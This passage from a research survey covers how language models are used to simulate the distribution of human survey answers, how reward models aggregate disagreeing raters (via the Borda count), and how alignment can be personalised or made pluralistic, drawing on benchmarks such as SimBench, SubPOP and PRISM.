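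In the softmax rule, only the product βV affects the choice probabilities, so halving every value and doubling β changes nothing. Reversing the sign of both also changes nothing, so the same choices could come from a person who usually picks what she likes or from one who usually picks what she hates. Researchers rule out the second reading by assuming that β is positive, but no choice data could confirm that assumption.

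Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd pairs. Once the policy is fully described, turning that description into an absurd pair takes only a few more words, such as "and she is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly this". A realistic account has to specify both her preferences and her biases. It implies the policy and contains further information, so it cannot be much simpler than the absurd accounts and will probably be more complex.

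The result does not limit prediction, because all the pairs predict the same choices. It becomes a problem when an assistant acts on someone's behalf and must decide whether to respect a choice or correct it. To do that, it needs assumptions that go beyond behaviour, and several are available:

- **A fixed form of error.** If people follow the softmax rule with a positive β, their most frequent choices reveal what they prefer. This treats every systematic bias as a preference, so a person who overweights small probabilities appears to like lottery tickets.
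- **Conditions under which people err less.** An observer might trust choices that someone makes with time, practice and clear information over choices made in a hurry. Preferences can also differ between those situations for good reasons.
- **Statements as evidence.** When someone says "I misread the question" or regrets a purchase, an observer can count the earlier choice as a mistake. Speech is behaviour too, so the observer has to assume that such statements are usually sincere and correct.
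- **Consistency across descriptions.** If only final wealth matters, someone who takes the certain $500 gain and then gambles to avoid the $500 loss must have made at least one mistake. The assumption does not settle which one, and a person who truly hates losing money would reject it.

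## Matching the spread of answers in a population

Distribution matching means prompting a model, reading out its answers or training it so that its answer probabilities equal the human proportions. If 30% of people would give a mistaken answer, that answer should make up 30% of a good synthetic sample, so a pollster doesn't have to decide which answers are mistakes.

### Three readouts of one item

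Suppose a city asks its residents whether to ban cars from the centre on Sundays, and 30% answer "yes", 45% "only in summer" and 25% "no". A researcher can obtain a model's distribution of answers to this question in three ways.

One way to get a distribution of answers from a model is to read the token probabilities of the option letters, as in the studies of GPT-3. Another is to sample repeatedly and count the answers. If each answer is a single letter from a fresh request at temperature 1, the share of each answer approaches its token probability. Researchers therefore often ask for a list, such as the answers of 30 residents in one reply, where each answer can depend on those already written. A third way is to ask the model to state the percentages directly.

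The model's figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical of post-trained models:

| | Yes | Only in summer | No | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0 |
| Token probabilities | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.60 |
| List of 30 answers | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Stated percentages | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.05 |

A researcher who used token probabilities would report a near consensus for the ban, while one who asked for percentages would find the summer compromise most popular.

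### Stated percentages and token probabilities

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the three readouts on American political opinions, opinions in different countries, and people's interest in reading 235 books. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered as members of a group such as Democrats. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers:

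| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Splitting the answers evenly among the options would have scored 0.363, so the token probabilities were worse than using no model at all.

Ignorance of the population cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from that bias, but it came much closer when it listed 30 flips or stated the percentages.

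Lists look somewhat worse than they are because 30 answers can only approximate a distribution. Even 30 perfect random draws from the human distribution would have had an error of 0.115. If this error and the error in the stated percentages combine like independent errors, 30 perfect draws from GPT-4's stated distribution would have an error of about √(0.229² + 0.115²), or 0.26. The short list would then explain about half of the gap between the two readouts for GPT-4, but less than a third for Claude Opus.

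The models were most accurate when they stated percentages, but even then they were not very accurate. On the two datasets where people also guessed the distributions, GPT-4 scored 0.204 and the human guessers 0.250. Meister and colleagues consider this a weak standard, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party. Given only a group label, the models also overestimated how much Democrats read. On average, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this error considerably.

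*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) examines where the advantage of stated percentages comes from, using three open-weight models and the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. When the models answered as people from a particular country, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. But the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer.

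Stated percentages did better because their spread was closer to that of human answers. Human answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, which were slightly too even, and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities, which were far too concentrated.

A readout that is slightly too even can score well even if the model has learned little about the population. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the stated percentages of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, even when the prompt didn't mention a country. The model was trained on almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options, so any flat distribution will be close to them.

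Liu, Kaneko and Chu also object that stated percentages do not describe what the model would answer if someone simply asked it the question. They propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

D = w × (token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (stated percentages).

They choose w so that the mixture's most likely answer usually matches that of the token probabilities, while the rest of the distribution stays close to the stated percentages. Across six models, the share of questions with matching top answers rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful for describing how a model behaves, but a pollster who only wants to predict the population would do better with the stated percentages alone.

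### Why more randomness is not enough

Raising the temperature seems an obvious way to spread out concentrated token probabilities. At temperature T, an option with probability pₖ gets the new probability

pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

In the car example, a temperature of 4 turns 90%, 8% and 2% into 52%, 28% and 20%, and lowers the distance from the residents' answers from 0.60 to 0.22. But "yes" remains the most likely answer at every temperature, although residents prefer "only in summer". The distance keeps falling as the temperature rises, and is lowest when all three options are equally likely, which discards everything the model has learned about the item.

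Adjusting the temperature has had mixed results. In the comparison by Meister and colleagues, it lowered GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273 but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on American opinion questions. The model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 as released and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Fine-tuning it on the proportions of people who gave each answer resulted in a distance of 0.13 on questions outside the training set. Choosing a separate temperature for every question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance.

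Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) show in *Probable but Not Valid* that repeated sampling also fails to reproduce the differences between people. Their data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about their work. The researchers gave 31 language models eleven facts about each of 30 employees, including age, education and position, and asked each model to answer as that person 20 times.

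The repeated answers had a median entropy of 0.32, compared with 1.36 for the employees as a whole. These are roughly equivalent to choosing among 1.4 and 3.9 equally likely options. A regression on the facts in the profiles, fitted to other employees, gave predictions with an entropy of 1.35. The profiles therefore revealed little about how someone would answer, and the models were far too certain. For all 31 models, the combined answers for all the profiles predicted each employee's answer better than the 20 answers for that employee's own profile.

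### Fitting the proportions of groups

Since changing the readout can't correct wrong proportions, several research teams have trained models on human answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the proportions of answers from 22 groups defined by traits such as education, income and party.

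The prompt names a group g and an item q. Training minimises the KL divergence of the model's token probabilities from the group's real proportions:

loss = average of KL(p_human(· | q, g), p_model(· | q, g)) over items and groups.

For each option, training changes the model's score before normalisation in proportion to p_human − p_model. In the car example, the differences are 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60 for "yes", +0.37 for "only in summer" and +0.23 for "no". Training therefore lowers the score for "yes" and raises the other two, and the scores stop changing when p_model equals p_human for every option. Unlike changing the temperature, training can change the ranking of the options.

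The researchers trained four base models and tested them on Pew surveys about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances:

| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split among the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
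| Mistral 7B, best prompt | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| Second sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the human floor, which sampling error sets. Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B closed about 40% of the gap between the best prompt and this floor on the new Pew topics, and half of the gap on the General Social Survey.

The gains also extended to age groups, which the training data did not include. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed 45% of the gap for them, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data. The model might only have become better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues prompted it with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at every level. After training, its answers were closest to those of people with similar education, as real people's answers are, even though the training data covered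 only two of the six levels. The original model did not show this pattern.

More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. The researchers extrapolate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the human floor.

### Learning from individual answers

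In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual people's answers instead of the proportion of people who gave each answer. They created SocSci210, the collection of experiments described earlier, which contains 2.9 million answers. The models learn to predict a participant's answer from a description of the participant and the experiment.

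The objective is similar to SubPOP's. The usual loss for one answer z is the negative log-likelihood, −log p_model(z), so the average loss over people with identical descriptions is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches the proportion who gave it. When descriptions differ, a model trained on individuals can also learn how traits combine, whereas SubPOP provides only the totals for each group. However, a researcher can build a dataset like SubPOP from published tables, without access to individual answers.

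On entirely new studies, the best version of the resulting model, Socrates, matched human distributions 26% better than the original Qwen2.5-14B and 13% better than GPT-4o. Training also reduced a measure of demographic bias by 10.6%. But Socrates still predicted individuals poorly, explaining less than 2% of the variance in people's deviations when Ahn and colleagues tested it on new studies.

Training on distributions can have side effects. Jo also fine-tuned the small Llama model on *Family Feud*, a game show whose contestants guess the most common answers in a survey of 100 people. The model's guesses improved, but it lost its ability to write creatively.

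*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) aims for a more general remedy. It reports that current post-training can weaken a model's ability to adapt to examples in its prompt, produce the full range of valid outputs, and match a given distribution. Its method is further post-training on Spectrum Suite, a dataset of tasks that require these abilities. The paper describes this as the first method to match distributions better than pretrained models do. That can only be true of general-purpose methods, because SubPOP had improved on pretrained models for survey questions eight months earlier.

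### Training a model to sample what it states

If a model's stated percentages are more accurate than its samples, training could make the samples match the percentages. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Sample What You Say* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another very small model. When they first told it to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Across several families of distributions, it usually described the target correctly but then sampled from a quite different distribution. The best method that required no training removed only 19% of the error.

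They used group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. This causes a problem when the goal is to match a distribution, because no single reply is right or wrong. If every reply gets the group's overall score instead, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

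Their solution gives each reply a reward that depends on how common its answer is among the others. For reply i with answer xᵢ,

reward = 2 × [q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)],

where q is the target probability and p̂₋ᵢ is the share of the other replies that give the same answer. Suppose the target for the car item is the model's stated 35%, 40% and 25%, and 11 replies contain eight "yes", two "only in summer" and one "no". For a "yes", seven of the other ten replies agree, so the reward is 2 × (0.35 − 0.70) = −0.70. For "only in summer" it is 2 × (0.40 − 0.10) = +0.60, and for "no" it is 2 × (0.25 − 0) = +0.50. On average, these rewards push the model's probabilities towards the target, using much the same difference as SubPOP's loss.

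After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target. The model also got better at sampling from kinds of distributions that were not in the training data, including opinion distributions given in the prompt, and it largely kept its general abilities.

The method can't correct a wrong target. If the model wrongly estimates that 80% of residents want the ban, training will only make its simulated answers match that figure more closely. For a simple survey, it is also easier to draw answers from the estimated percentages with a random number generator.

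### SimBench

These studies use different questions and measures, so their scores are hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one benchmark. The datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Latin America and Europe, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries.

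Every item is a multiple-choice question, and the model has to predict how a described group answered it. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 items answered by each dataset's whole population. The other has 6,343 combinations of an item and a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49, and uses questions on which groups differ substantially. The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of an even split:

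score = 100 × (1 − TV of model / TV of even split).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than an even split scores 0. If people's answers are almost evenly split, the denominator is close to zero and small errors produce very large negative scores. Hu and colleagues therefore use the average denominator for each dataset.

They tested 45 models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
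| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B, the best base model | 15.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | −21.4 |

Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. On the whole-population items, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average distance of 0.197, compared with 0.335 for an even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score but dates from February 2025, so that score does not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Scores generally rose with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning.

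The models did best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes, and worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. Their predictions for conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and jokes were often less accurate than assuming an even split among the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from expressing socially undesirable views. That could explain the results for conspiracy beliefs and manipulative attitudes, but is unlikely to explain those for jokes.

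Predicting how specific groups would answer was harder than predicting how the whole population would. For the five best models, naming a group lowered the score on the same questions by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, and smallest for gender, at 1.2.

### Consensus and contested items

The benchmark's best-known finding is that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, improves scores on items where people largely agree and lowers them where people are more evenly divided. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and grouped the items by the normalised entropy of human answers. Where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about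 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question means a split of about 76% to 24%.

There is a plausible mechanism. Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually rewards good answers while penalising departures from the original model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_base × exp(r / b),

where r is the answer's reward and b is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model is split 55% to 45% between two answers, and raters slightly prefer the first, so its reward is higher by 0.2. With b at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the first answer's probability rises to 90%. A slight preference among raters can therefore remove most of the disagreement, which helps when people agree with the raters and hurts when they don't agree with one another.

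But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the researchers used token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the tuned ones. When they also used token probabilities for tuned models, those models scored much lower, often far below zero. Some of the benefit on consensus items may therefore come from using stated percentages.

Base models may also need little knowledge to have an advantage on contested items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers almost evenly on any question, once the order of the options no longer affected the answers. If people are split 55% to 45%, an even split is 5 points off. A model that predicts 75% to 25% identifies the majority correctly but is 20 points off.

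Overall, tuning still helped the larger models. In a statistical analysis, Hu and colleagues split its effect into a direct gain of 6.5 points, which they attribute to better instruction following, and a loss of 1.7 points from reduced spread. They also tested Centaur, the Llama model trained on psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the original Llama 3.1 70B and 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version. They see Centaur as evidence that training on human choices can improve a model while preserving the spread of its answers. But Minitaur, the much smaller version of Centaur, scored 14.5, so the benefit of this training is hard to predict.

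### Relations between items

A synthetic sample can match the share of people giving each answer to every question and still misrepresent which answers the same people give together. Suppose 40% of residents support both the Sunday ban and higher parking charges, 40% support neither, and 10% support each measure alone. Each measure then has 50% support. A program that draws the two answers separately will reproduce both totals, but only 25% of its simulated residents will support both measures, instead of 40%. A politician who relied on this sample would underestimate support for the whole package.

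Personas help only as far as they explain the connection. For answers X and Y,

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | profile)] + Cov(E[X | profile], E[Y | profile]).

The first term measures how the answers are related among people with the same profile, and drawing each answer separately sets it to zero. The second term measures the relation that comes from differences between profiles, which separate draws can preserve.

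Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this loss in their audit of the Lithuanian questionnaire. They tested 47 models that write their answers as text and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale. Each model answered for the same 100 employees. They also fitted a Gaussian copula to the answers of the other 163 employees. This statistical model learns each item's distribution and the correlations between items, then generates artificial respondents.

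In the table, 1 is a perfect match with all 263 employees. The second column compares the pattern of correlations between items, not their average strength:

| Source of answers | Item distributions | Pattern of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 real employees | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Separate draws from the human distributions | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Median text-writing model | 0.75 | 0.73 |
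| Jev, expected answer rounded to the scale | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Jev, one random draw per item | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Drawing answers at random from Jev, one of the decision models, improved the item distributions but roughly halved the match with the correlations between items. The same trade-off appeared in all 14 decision models. A researcher who checked only the item distributions would therefore choose random drawing, even though it reproduces the correlations less well.

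Models that write all 68 answers in one reply can keep them consistent, because each answer can depend on the earlier ones, but they tend to make the answers too consistent. The average correlation between items was 0.36 for the median text-writing model and 0.25 for the 100 real employees. The excess correlation affects research that looks for causes. The audit included seven cases in which one variable might influence another through a third, and the human data showed no indirect effect in any of them. The median text-writing model produced two false effects, gpt-5.4-mini produced six, and the copula produced none.

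The audit covers one questionnaire and a non-random sample of only 100 respondents. With so few respondents, its overall score couldn't reliably distinguish the best language models from a second group of real people. The contrast between the readouts is more reliable because it comes from the same models and profiles. When human data from a similar population exist, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend the copula over a language model.

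### A perfect sample of the wrong people

A sample can match the distribution of answers to every item, and every relation between items, and still be wrong about every person in it. Predictor 2 in the earlier example gave each person another person's complete set of answers, so it matched both distributions and the relation between the two items, but all six of its predictions were wrong.

The same exchange can be made among any number of people whose answers differ. By the earlier formula, randomly reassigning complete sets of answers in a large sample gives twice the squared error of predicting the item mean for everyone. A synthetic population can therefore match the real distribution of answers perfectly and still predict individuals much less accurately than the item means do.

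In the audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested individual predictions by scoring each decision model's probabilities against the employee's own answers, using a measure that penalises distant errors on the rating scale more than near ones. Their baseline predicted the same distribution of answers for every employee, taken from the 163 employees outside the test group. All 14 decision models did worse than this baseline, by 6% to 55%. Most of the loss came from errors in the average distribution, which better distribution matching could reduce. But there was little to gain beyond that, since a regression trained on other employees' profiles and answers improved on the baseline by only 1.0%.

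## Representing people who hold different values

Someone who takes $40 for certain instead of a box worth $50 on average may be making a mistake, judged by expected value. Researchers have no such agreed standard for value judgements, so they can't count the view that doctors should never help a patient to die as an error, even if most people disagree with it. Some philosophers hold that moral questions do have correct answers, but they disagree about what those answers are.

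Values can rest on factual mistakes. One parent may oppose compulsory vaccination because she believes that vaccines cause autism, and another because he objects to all compulsory medical treatment. A simulated poll has to include both parents' answers. An assistant talking to them should correct her false belief, but it has no similar reason to correct his principle.

### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to respond when people's values differ. Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. Steerable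 pluralism means answering faithfully from a requested perspective, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

Suppose 55% of people in a country think doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill adults die, and 45% disagree. A model that sets out the main arguments on both sides achieves Overton pluralism, but if it says "yes" whenever someone demands a one-word answer, its answers don't match the population's split. A model that says "yes" to a random 55% of users and "no" to the rest does match the split, but each user sees only one view. If it still answers at random when a user asks for the view of a committed opponent, it isn't steerable either.

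*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers must decide whether to define success by the judgements of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. A model that matches a national split of 55% to 45% could be wrong about every region.

The first aim, presenting every view side by side, can create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reducing this by stating how much support each view has. The second, answering from a requested perspective, can produce a stereotype if the label for that perspective is too broad, as with demographic personas.

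### How well models represent opinions

Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for testing how well models represent people's opinions. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, compares models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extends the comparison to other countries. As Sorensen and colleagues recount, the OpinionQA study found that post-trained models resembled the public less than their base versions did. The GlobalOpinionQA study found that post-trained models put most of their probability on a few answers. Sorensen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own tests, where Gemma 7B's Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training. OpinionQA uses token probabilities, which later work found to be a poor measure for post-trained models, so such comparisons may understate how much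 those models have learned about public opinion.

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a similar method with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. They scored the match on each question as 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options:

| Questions about | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
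| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Other subjects | 92.8% | 89.5% |

The researchers conclude that the models match opinion worst on religion, but the table shows that each model scored lower in another category. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for GPT-4o-mini was also about the same on religious questions as on others, and for Gemini it was slightly smaller. A score of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that split its answers evenly among four ordered options would score 83% against a population divided 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

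Asking in the local language sometimes helped. For Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala lowered Gemma 3 12B's Jensen–Shannon divergence (where 1 means no overlap) from 0.47 to 0.32, although another measure of distance barely changed. For Taiwan, the divergence of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, stayed above 0.8 in both English and Chinese.

A separate test checked for stereotypes about religious groups in India. GPT-4o-mini tended to find negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims more plausible than positive ones, and did the opposite for Hindus and Sikhs. The largest gap was 29 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 29-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons, so the bias was small in any single comparison.

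### Same verdict, different reasons

A model can also agree with people about what is wrong but give different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgements from three human annotators on each of 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases.

When annotators or models judged an everyday action to be wrong, they also selected the principles behind their judgement from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and justice. Agreement between two parties was the number of principles both selected divided by the number at least one selected. It averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, but 0.69 between two of the three leading models.

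Machidon and colleagues emphasise the difference between people and models, but people also disagreed with one another about the reasons. The similarity between the models is a bigger problem for anyone building a synthetic sample. The three models are similar even though they come from different companies, so combining them would probably not restore the variety of human reasons. The human figures come from only five annotators, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

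*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' explanations by stage of moral development and found that every model's mix of stages was very different from the human mix. Some models used the language of the highest stages while choosing actions more typical of lower ones.

Majority verdicts also hide how divided people are. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the actions that models recommended with people's preferences. Even in situations where people split about evenly, repeated answers from one model usually agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The paper leaves open what a model should do in such cases.

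### One reward model for people who disagree

Some of this uniformity may come from the rewards in post-training. Developers often set them with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of replies to give each reply a score. The usual Bradley–Terry reward model applies the softmax rule to two replies:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons, so a single set of scores has to serve people who disagree.

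Suppose an assistant can give four replies to a question about assisted dying. It can argue for legalisation, argue against it, propose a compromise that covers only patients in their last weeks, or refuse to discuss the subject. The 55% who support legalisation rank the replies in the order for, compromise, refusal, against. The other 45% rank them against, compromise, refusal, for. Fitting one reward model to comparisons of all pairs gives these scores:

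| Reply | People who rank it first | Average share preferring it to another reply | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0% | 67% | 0.53 |
| For legalisation | 55% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Against legalisation | 45% | 45% | −0.16 |
| Refusal | 0% | 33% | −0.53 |

The compromise gets the highest score although nobody ranks it first. In a direct comparison, 55% of people prefer the reply for legalisation to the compromise, but the fitted scores imply that only 41% do. Without the refusal, the averages would be 55% for the reply supporting legalisation, 50% for the compromise and 45% for the reply opposing it, so the reply supporting legalisation would score highest. Including a reply that nobody wants can therefore change which reply the assistant learns to give.

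Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score, pooled training ranks replies by their Borda count:

Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other replies b.

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them. It tends to favour broadly acceptable candidates, which may be what people want from an assistant they share. But it doesn't account for how strongly each person prefers one candidate over another.

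Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income American students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while each of the others gives it a value of 20. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, yet 80% of users would prefer a reply that leaves it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't show how strong a preference is.

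Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the assisted-dying example, supporters of legalisation could falsely mark the refusal as better than the compromise. The compromise's average would then fall from 67% to 48%, and the supporters' favourite reply would win with 55%.

A similar problem can arise when developers train a model on majority labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Its results suggest that majority labels make a classifier overconfident on the posts where annotators disagree. The evidence comes from one dataset and an old type of model, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis that the same happens in reward models.

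### Reward models that keep the disagreement

A reward model can instead predict a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each reply has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks a reply whose value depends on something the model cannot see, such as who is judging it.

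One test of the idea used data in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone, and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model detected the conflict. But this conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method can detect differences in people's values.

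Comparisons alone do not fully determine these distributions, since doubling every μ and σ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels to solve this. A mean and a standard deviation also can't distinguish two opposed camps from a population spread around the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks, and these appear more often for examples with more divided human ratings.

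These methods can show that people disagree, but not who holds which view. If a developer then trains the assistant on the mean score, everyone still gets the same kind of reply. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training methods designed for diversity can also reduce several acceptable answers to one. Another approach combines separate language models for different communities, weighting each model by its community's share of the population. As Jo points out, this assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

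### Learning what a new person prefers

To adapt a model to individuals, researchers need to know who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. They encouraged participants to discuss controversial subjects and their personal values. Participants rated up to four opening replies on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", and the dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

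No model satisfied most people. If American participants saw the most popular model's reply alongside replies from three randomly chosen models, they would prefer it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A model chosen by 100 white Americans served non-white Americans less well than one chosen by a representative group of 100.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tried to learn such differences from a few examples. They give each person i a reward function that is a weighted sum of two shared functions:

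rᵢ = wᵢ₁φ₁ + wᵢ₂φ₂.

The researchers train the starting weights to need only a small adjustment to fit a new person. The table shows how often several methods picked the reply a person preferred, for people whose data was left out of the main training. Each of these people first supplied some comparisons so that the personalised methods could adapt.

| Method | PRISM | Summaries of Reddit posts |
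|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Best earlier personalised method | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Personalisation added 1.0 percentage point on PRISM and 1.8 points on the Reddit data, where each new person supplied 50 comparisons. Random guessing would score 50%, so most of what the models could predict was common to everyone. Without a measure of how consistently people repeat their own choices (a test-retest ceiling), it is unclear how much of the remaining error better models could remove.

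Accuracy was only about 38% for the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest scores, but this doesn't prove that the model represents their preferences poorly, because chance alone could produce a figure that low. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every domain, although near-perfect accuracy was possible.

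People also differ in how generously they use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, converted a pooled reward model's score r into a predicted rating for each person j:

predicted rating = αⱼr + βⱼ.

The method pulls αⱼ and βⱼ towards the population average, more strongly for people who have given fewer ratings. On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings from people already in the data by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from βⱼ, which raises or lowers all of a person's ratings by the same amount.

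As long as αⱼ is positive, the correction cannot change which of two replies the model ranks higher, so it captures more about how people score than about what they value. For someone who has given no ratings, it returns the pooled prediction. Demographic details could not replace the missing ratings, because they explained very little of the variation in people's α and β.

### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) described people's values in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro used some of a person's past ratings to write a value profile, which might mention a high tolerance for offensive language. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model then used the profile to predict that person's other ratings. In one example, the model predicted whether a person would rate choosing not to get a vaccine as moral, immoral or dependent on context. It gave "moral" a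 probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile put the collective good first.

The researchers measured the information in a profile as the reduction in prediction loss:

information = loss with no information about the person − loss with the profile.

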